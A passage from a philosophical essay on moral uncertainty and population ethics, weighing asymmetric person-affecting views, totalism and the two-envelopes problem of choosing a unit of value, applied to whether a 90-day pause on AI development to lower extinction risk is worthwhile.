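- Thomas's "narrow, soft" view: (necessary + bad) offset by good

"Offset" means that good lives can cancel an opposing reason but can't outweigh it. Thomas introduces it because harm minimisation counts too heavily against new lives. Suppose that Eve, if created, will have 100 units of welfare unless a tossed coin lands on its edge, in which case she will have −1. If only the possible harm counts, we ought not to create her, or anyone else, since anybody might have a bad life. On Thomas's two views, Eve's good prospects cancel the small risk, so we may create her but don't have to.

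A 90-day pause that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 8.2 million necessary people, but 15.3 million of them would die during the pause, for a net loss of 7.1 million lives. If one in every 1,000 of the 70 trillion future lives is as bad as a typical life is good, the pause would also lead to an expected 69.9 billion more happy lives and 70 million more miserable ones.

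| Theory | Value of the pause, in lives |
|---|---|
| Totalism | +69.9 billion |
| Harm minimisation | −77.1 million |
| Narrow, hard | −7.1 million |
| Narrow, soft | 0 |

These asymmetric theories and totalism all count the welfare of necessary people and the misery of future people. Either could set the scale, and both give the same exchange rate, because totalism and Thomas's formulas all give a miserable future year the same weight as an equal loss to Ann. The rates would differ if an asymmetric theory gave future misery double weight. A unit of Ann's welfare would then count equally on that theory and totalism if we held the value of her year constant, but half as much on the asymmetric theory if we held the value of future misery constant.

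Passing the check weakens one reason for thinking that living people count for more on the person-affecting side, though it doesn't prove that the units are the same size. Someone who gives Ann's suffering extra weight because Ann is already here can't explain why the suffering of a person born in a thousand years should weigh just as much. They could say that everyone who ever exists has a special claim, but then they need to explain why a totalist shouldn't say the same.

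The asymmetry also makes it harder to use the theories in the expected-value rule. Suppose a couple could have no child, have Ben with 40 good years, or have Ben with 50. On Thomas's narrow views, having no child is on a par with either of the others, but having Ben with 50 years is better than having him with 40 by 10 units. No three values for the options fit all of those comparisons. The rule still works for a choice between a pause and no pause, because it needs only the difference between the two. With several possible lengths of pause, the rule needs a way to choose among more than two options, and Thomas adapts one from voting theory.

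### What extinction is worth on these views

Under harm minimisation, extinction can be good. If more than about 1 in 8,500 future lives is as bad as a typical life is good, preventing those lives outweighs the deaths of all 8.2 billion people now alive. Karnofsky, arguing the utilitarian side, similarly says that someone who counts only the bad lives should hope for extinction even if humanity has a 99% chance of a flourishing future and a 1% chance of an equally large dystopia.

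This is a problem for swamping as well. Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory favours extinction by an amount that grows without limit as the future gets larger, but harm minimisation does. For someone with 1% credence in totalism and 99% in harm minimisation, extinction comes out better if more than about 1% of future lives are miserable. A larger future doesn't shift the balance towards totalism, because it multiplies the misery too. Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry does not support opposition to having children, and Thomas's offsets are one way to keep it from doing so.

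On the narrow, hard view, if happy future lives outweigh miserable ones, only the effects on necessary people remain. The break-even point for the pause is then 1 in 540, as it is on presentism. Combining the view with totalism also raises the same questions about the exchange rate.

On the narrow, soft view, by contrast, it is always permissible to maximise expected total welfare, because the good lives cancel any reason against doing so. Someone who is unsure between this view and totalism should therefore follow totalism, however small her credence in it and whatever the exchange rate. She doesn't need the agreement premise to reach this conclusion.

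Thomas ends with a choice between leaving things as they are, removing a small risk of extinction, and preventing a "drab" future that contains many bad lives as well as good ones. Both improvements require some sacrifice from present people. Leaving things as they are is wrong on all four of Thomas's theories, two of which are "wide" theories that also favour creating better-off people in place of different, worse-off ones. All four theories permit preventing the drab future and two require it, but none requires removing the risk of extinction.

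For AI, this means that what would follow a takeover matters. Suppose a takeover that killed everyone would also lead to 70 billion more miserable lives than a human-led future, perhaps because the AIs themselves could suffer. On presentism, those lives don't count, and the pause still has to lower the risk by 1 in 540. On harm minimisation and both of Thomas's narrow views, we have a reason to pause if doing so lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 5,100, even though the happy lives a takeover would prevent add nothing to that reason.

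## Setting the scale by future people instead of present people

The calculations for the pause have all measured value in present people's lives. Using a future person's life as the unit instead can reverse the verdict.

Suppose someone gives equal credence to two views. A future person counts as much as a present one on the equal view, but only a thousandth as much on the discounting view. She can either save one present person or make sure that 100 future people come to exist.

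| | Equal view | Discounting view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A present person is worth 1 on both views* | | | |
| One present person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 future people | 100 | 0.1 | 50.05 |
| *A future person is worth 1 on both views* | | | |
| One present person | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| 100 future people | 100 | 100 | 100 |

She should choose the future people on the first scale and the present person on the second, although neither her credences nor the two views have changed. The same reversal happens for any number of future people from 2 to 500.

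### Why the two averages disagree

On the first scale, a future person is worth either 1 or 0.001 present people, which averages 0.5005, so a present person is worth about 2 future people. On the second scale, a present person is worth either 1 or 1,000 future people, which averages 500.5. The results differ because averaging a ratio and then inverting it isn't the same as inverting it and then averaging, and the gap grows as the possible values move further apart.

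The two-envelopes puzzle rests on the same fact. You hold one of two envelopes and know only that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope has either half or double what yours has, so on average it seems to contain 1.25 times as much, which would make swapping worthwhile. But after swapping, you would have the same reason to swap back. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you gain $10 by swapping if you hold the smaller sum and lose $10 if you hold the larger, so on average you gain nothing. The mistake was to use "the amount in my envelope" as a unit, because it meant $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

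Counting in dollars settles the puzzle, but morality has no equivalent unit. The equal view favours the future people by 99 on both scales, while the discounting view favours the present person by 0.9 on the first scale and 900 on the second. Changing the scale therefore multiplies every value on the discounting view by 1,000, which is the same as setting k, the extra weight of living people, at 1,000. The two options tie when k is 110.

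*Multiplier arguments are often flawed* (2024) applies the point to a common argument about charity, which holds that if option B would be more than 100 times as good as option A on some odd but possible assumptions, B must be better overall unless we are 99% sure that those assumptions are false. But suppose two charities each do either 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, with equal and independent chances. Averaged over the four equally likely outcomes, each charity does 250.5 times as much good as the other, even though neither is the better choice.

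The post says that people have used this argument to favour the long-term future, and accepts that it works if A has the same value under all the assumptions. In the argument for delaying AI, A is the welfare of present people, so this condition is the agreement premise.

How much the choice of scale matters for the 90-day pause depends on how little the future counts on the less generous view. For someone with half her credence in the equal view and half in the discounting view, the break-even risk reduction is 1 in 2.3 million if present people set the scale and 1 in 9,700 if future people do. Even someone certain of the discounting view should accept the pause for any reduction above about 1 in 5,100, because 70 trillion future people, each counted as a thousandth of a present person, still count for more than everyone now alive. For the person with evenly split credence, the choice of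 scale changes the verdict in only one of the nine combinations of starting risk and research progress considered earlier, the one with the lowest risk and the slowest progress.

### Two elephants or one human

People have mostly debated this reversal in connection with animals. In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines that we can spare either one human or two elephants the same pain. He supposes that elephants have a quarter as many neurons as humans (a figure he knows is outdated), and that there is a 50% chance we should weight animals by neurons and a 50% chance we should count them all equally. Measured in humans, the two elephants are worth either ½ or 2, averaging 1.25, so we should help the elephants. Measured in pairs of elephants, the human is worth either 2 or ½, also averaging 1.25, so we should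 help the human.

Tomasik thinks the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we have settled on a measure of happiness but don't know how much elephants have. The human has a known amount, the elephants have half or twice that amount, and we should help the elephants. Moral uncertainty is different, he argues, because it involves two value functions, and either can be multiplied by any positive number without changing how it ranks the options. If we multiply the neuron-counting function by 1,000, the human is worth 500.5 on average and the elephants 251. He sees no correct multiplier, and would rather treat the two views as factions in a moral parliament that bargain over resources.

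In another of his examples, which bears directly on extinction, Jim has a happy childhood, then dies of cancer at 23 after months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, while a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering extra weight, thinks the suffering was ten times as important as the happiness.

| | Traditional view | Negative view | Average |
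|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness is worth 10 on both views | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 100 = −90 | −40.5 |
| Suffering is worth −1 on both views | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | 4.05 |

If most future lives were like Jim's, a person divided between these two views would have to conclude that extinction prevents something bad in the first row and something good in the second. Fixing the value of present people's lives doesn't help, because her doubt is about how to weigh suffering in anybody's life. So we need a further assumption about which part of a life the theories agree on before we can use the shared scale to show that extinction is a loss.

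### Karnofsky's two methods

Karnofsky faced the problem when deciding how Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, should divide money between causes. In a 2018 update on that process, he compared an "animal-inclusive" view, on which a chicken counts at least 1% as much as a human, with a "human-centric" view, on which it counts for nothing.

His method A uses an improved human life as the unit. Anyone with more than 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view should then value a chicken at more than 0.1% of a human. He expected this to send a great deal of money to animal welfare, because helping chickens is so cheap. Method B uses an improved chicken life as the unit. A human life is then worth fewer than 100 chicken lives on the animal-inclusive view and "an astronomical number" on the human-centric view, so 10% credence in the human-centric view has nearly the same effect as certainty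 in it.

Karnofsky found method A more intuitive. It implies that more is at stake if animals count, and he thought this was correct. But he knew of no clear principle for choosing it, and suggested that the two views might have no common measure at all. This was one of his reasons for planning to divide the money into "buckets", each spent according to a different worldview. He expected to recommend putting at least half of the money into buckets devoted to the long-term future.

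He was also drawn to a rule that needs no exchange rate. We should take an option if it would do an exceptional amount of good on one plausible worldview and sacrifice only a modest and ordinary amount on another. What counts as exceptional or ordinary depends on each worldview's own standards. A pause that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 70 billion future lives, which is surely exceptional on totalism. But on presentism it would lose a net 7.1 million lives, about a ninth of all deaths in a year, and a presentist could fairly deny that this is modest.

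### Starting from what we know directly

In 2024, Michael St. Jules, an animal welfare researcher, defended method A by arguing that we learn what suffering is by suffering, and that we value relief from it before we have any theory of how the brain produces it. If scientists found that humans had fewer neurons than previously thought, a toothache would be just as bad as before. When we wonder about suffering in chickens, we are asking how far they have what we know from our own suffering. St. Jules compares this with finding out that ice is water, which means the world contains more water than we thought but doesn't change how much liquid water there is.

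On this account, much of the uncertainty about chickens is factual, so we can hold human welfare constant and let chicken welfare vary. Derek Shiller, in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* (2024), uses similar reasoning to defend Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' moral weight. Those estimates assume a single moral theory, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and the uncertainty is about which behaviours and brain features indicate them. Shiller notes that a person with a migraine shouldn't feel any better or worse on learning how much chickens suffer.

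St. Jules acknowledges that even humans don't provide a single unit. An unpleasant feeling might matter twice as much as a frustrated preference or half as much, and the reversal then appears within one person's life. He proposes calculating separately from each human starting point and combining the results by some method that doesn't require a common scale.

The researcher Carl Shulman objected that Rethink Priorities had built its conclusion into its choice of unit. If we fix the value of an elephant, and moral importance grows with the amount of computation in a brain, then a fly is worth almost nothing. Even 99% credence in this view makes little difference, because the remaining 1% still gives the fly a sizeable average value. If we fix the fly's value instead, 1% credence in the same view makes the elephant immensely valuable. Shulman warned that fixing the value of a large mind would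 lead us to extend moral concern from insects to thermostats, and eventually to electrons.

Readers of Shiller's post also objected on grounds of symmetry. Imagine that a human and an alien can rescue only one of their two drifting companions, one human and one alien. The human thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25% chance that they have a tenth as many and a 25% chance that they have ten times as many. If value depends on the number of neurons, the alien is worth 3.025 humans on average, so the human wants to save the alien. The alien reasons the same way and wants to save the human. Defenders of human units accepted that this is odd but denied that it is irrational, since each knows only its own experience from the inside.

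Another reader described someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain, and who thinks an alien's welfare may matter half as much as a human's, as much, or twice as much. With no experience to measure by, she is indifferent between helping the alien and helping the human, so she would switch from the alien to the human for a penny. Once she has felt something and fixed her scale by it, she will pay two pennies to switch back, whatever the experience was like. She ends up a penny poorer and could have predicted this from the start. One answer was that no human has ever been in her position. Another was that sensible prior beliefs about how intense experience might be would remove the guaranteed loss, because her first experience would then be evidence about how humans compare with aliens. A critic replied that nobody who uses human units does this calculation.

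### What carries over to future people

The argument from direct knowledge doesn't transfer easily to future people. Ann's good years are more familiar to us than a chicken's, but the same is true of Ben's. Nobody suspects that a person born in 2300 would enjoy music or suffer from toothache only a thousandth as much as we do. We know from our own lives how much welfare a good year contains, whoever lives it. But totalists and presentists disagree about whether we have any reason to create someone who will live such a year, and this knowledge doesn't settle that. By Tomasik's standard, uncertainty about that question is moral uncertainty, for which he thinks no multiplier is correct.

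St. Jules reached a similar conclusion. He found his argument much less convincing when he extended it to person-affecting views and total utilitarianism. A defender of a person-affecting view may care that things go well for individuals from their own points of view, rather than about welfare as such, and merely possible people have no point of view. Each side can then say that the other is gravely mistaken about what matters, and St. Jules expects the two-envelopes problem to return, with either theory's foundation as a possible unit.

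He also noted that Riedener treats some person-affecting views differently from others. If a view is only about welfare, Riedener thinks reasons to benefit existing people should have the same strength on that view as on total utilitarianism. If it is a Kantian view, becoming a utilitarian might mean we had badly misjudged many of our other reasons too. Reasons to benefit people could then be stronger on utilitarianism, and other reasons stronger on the Kantian view, so the two theories' treatment of Ann's welfare wouldn't determine the scale.

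The argument from direct knowledge does apply to the minds that might replace us. The earlier calculation, which averaged a 50% chance of no AI welfare with a 50% chance of human-level welfare, used human welfare as the unit. That choice is reasonable if the doubt is about whether AIs feel anything like what we feel, because that doubt is factual. We would still have to estimate the probabilities, and Shiller advises against simply extending Rethink Priorities' method to non-biological systems. Shulman's complaint also applies. With human welfare fixed, the possibility that AIs feel nothing can reduce their average value only to zero, whereas a 1% chance that some enormous digital mind has a million times a human's welfare raises its average value to that of 10,000 humans.

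A better reason to fix the value of present people is that many people, like Maya, are sure how much their neighbours matter and unsure only about future people. The future scale suits someone who is sure how much any life adds to the world but suspects that living people also have a special claim that would make them count 1,000 times as much as future people.

This second kind of doubt is plausible. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* reports a similar doubt about hedonism. When the writer imagines believing that only pleasure and suffering matter, he loses most of his concern to save lives, because what moved him was that people want to live. Suppose saving lives is worth 1 if hedonism is true and 1,000 if it is false, while helping animals is worth 500 if it is true and 1 if it is false. With equal credence in each possibility, saving lives wins by 500.5 to 250.5, even though helping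 animals wins easily if hedonism is true. Similarly, someone who imagines becoming a totalist may feel their concern for Ann shrink, and the scale that holds Ann's value fixed would then misrepresent what they believe.

### When future people count for nothing

So far, the less generous view has given future people some weight. A strict person-affecting view gives merely possible people none, so future people can't set the scale. Rescaling presentism so that a future person counts for 1 would mean dividing Ann's value by 0. Present people can still set the scale, because both theories give them a positive value.

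St. Jules made the same point about chickens. If there is any chance that chickens don't matter at all, the average value of a human measured in chickens is infinite or undefined, because it involves dividing by zero. He considered replacing the zero with an infinitesimal to allow the division, but objected that this amounts to denying that chickens might not matter. He conceded that measuring in human units has a similar problem, since any particular kind of human welfare might not matter either.

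At first sight this is a decisive advantage for the present scale. But it is suspicious that the advantage disappears if the future person's value is a millionth instead of zero. For someone with half her credence in totalism and half in the other view, the break-even points for the pause are:

| Value of a future person on the other view | Present people set the scale | Future people set the scale |
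|---|---|---|
| One tenth of a present person | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 830,000 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 9,700 |
| One millionth | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 550 |
| Zero | 1 in 2.3 million | undefined |

The right-hand column approaches 1 in 540, the break-even point for a convinced presentist. A defender of the future scale could therefore accept what the division by zero implies, that presentism should decide the matter whenever we have any credence in it. Presentism would then swamp totalism, instead of the other way round. At a millionth, the choice of scale already changes the verdict in six of the nine combinations of risk and research progress.

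We could also get round the zero by using a third view. On the discounting view, a future person counts a thousandth as much as a present one. Presentism and the discounting view agree about Ann, so we could give her the same value on both. We could then link the discounting view to totalism by giving Ben the same value on those two. Ann would then be worth 1,000 times as much on presentism as on totalism. But if the intermediate view gave Ben a millionth of Ann's value, she would be worth a million times as much. The result depends on an intermediate view that the person may not believe. If present people set the scale throughout, we get the same answer with any intermediate view or none.

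A participant in the debate about animals proposed avoiding the choice of unit by taking the geometric mean of the ratios. For two equally likely views, this means multiplying the ratios and taking the square root. In the opening example, a future person is worth about 0.032 present people and a present person is worth about 32 future people. These figures are inverses, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the verdict. Shulman objected that such averages can be badly wrong. If we compared humanity's mass with one person's by taking the geometric mean of twelve measures, eleven of which were mass per head, humanity would come out less than ten times as heavy. The method fails completely with strict presentism, which gives future people no weight, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Even someone with 99% credence in totalism would have to ignore future people.

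Whether the zero is an accident depends on why a theory has it. *Utilitarianism and Interests* notes that some philosophers accept impersonal reasons but think that reasons to benefit particular individuals are sometimes stronger. For them, Ben's happiness can still provide a weaker reason to create him, and how much weaker is a matter of degree. If one of these philosophers lowered her estimate of that reason's weight from a millionth to zero, it would be strange for such a tiny change to determine the unit.

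Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends the view that the happiness in a new life gives us a reason that can make creating it permissible, but no reason that could require us to create it. Suffering in a new life does give us a requiring reason against creating it. Happiness has zero requiring weight because, on Pummer's view, reasons depend on what could be said for or against an act from the points of view of particular individuals. The zero is therefore not a low estimate that more evidence might have raised slightly.

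If the zero is of this second kind, it gives us information about the scale. Suppose a totalist comes to think that living people count for more than she had believed. However much she raises Ann's value, Ben will still be worth something, so she won't have become a presentist. To become one, she has to reduce Ben's value to zero, and that explains the difference between the two theories without any change in Ann's value.

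Setting the scale by the people both theories count isn't biased towards the present. If someone were unsure between totalism and a view on which only future generations matter, under the same rule she would give future people the same value in both theories.

This is a principled reason to reject the future scale for strict presentism, but it is weaker than the agreement premise. If a totalist comes to believe that living people have a special claim, she may raise Ann's value at the same time as she takes Ben's away, and the division by zero can't show that she is mistaken.
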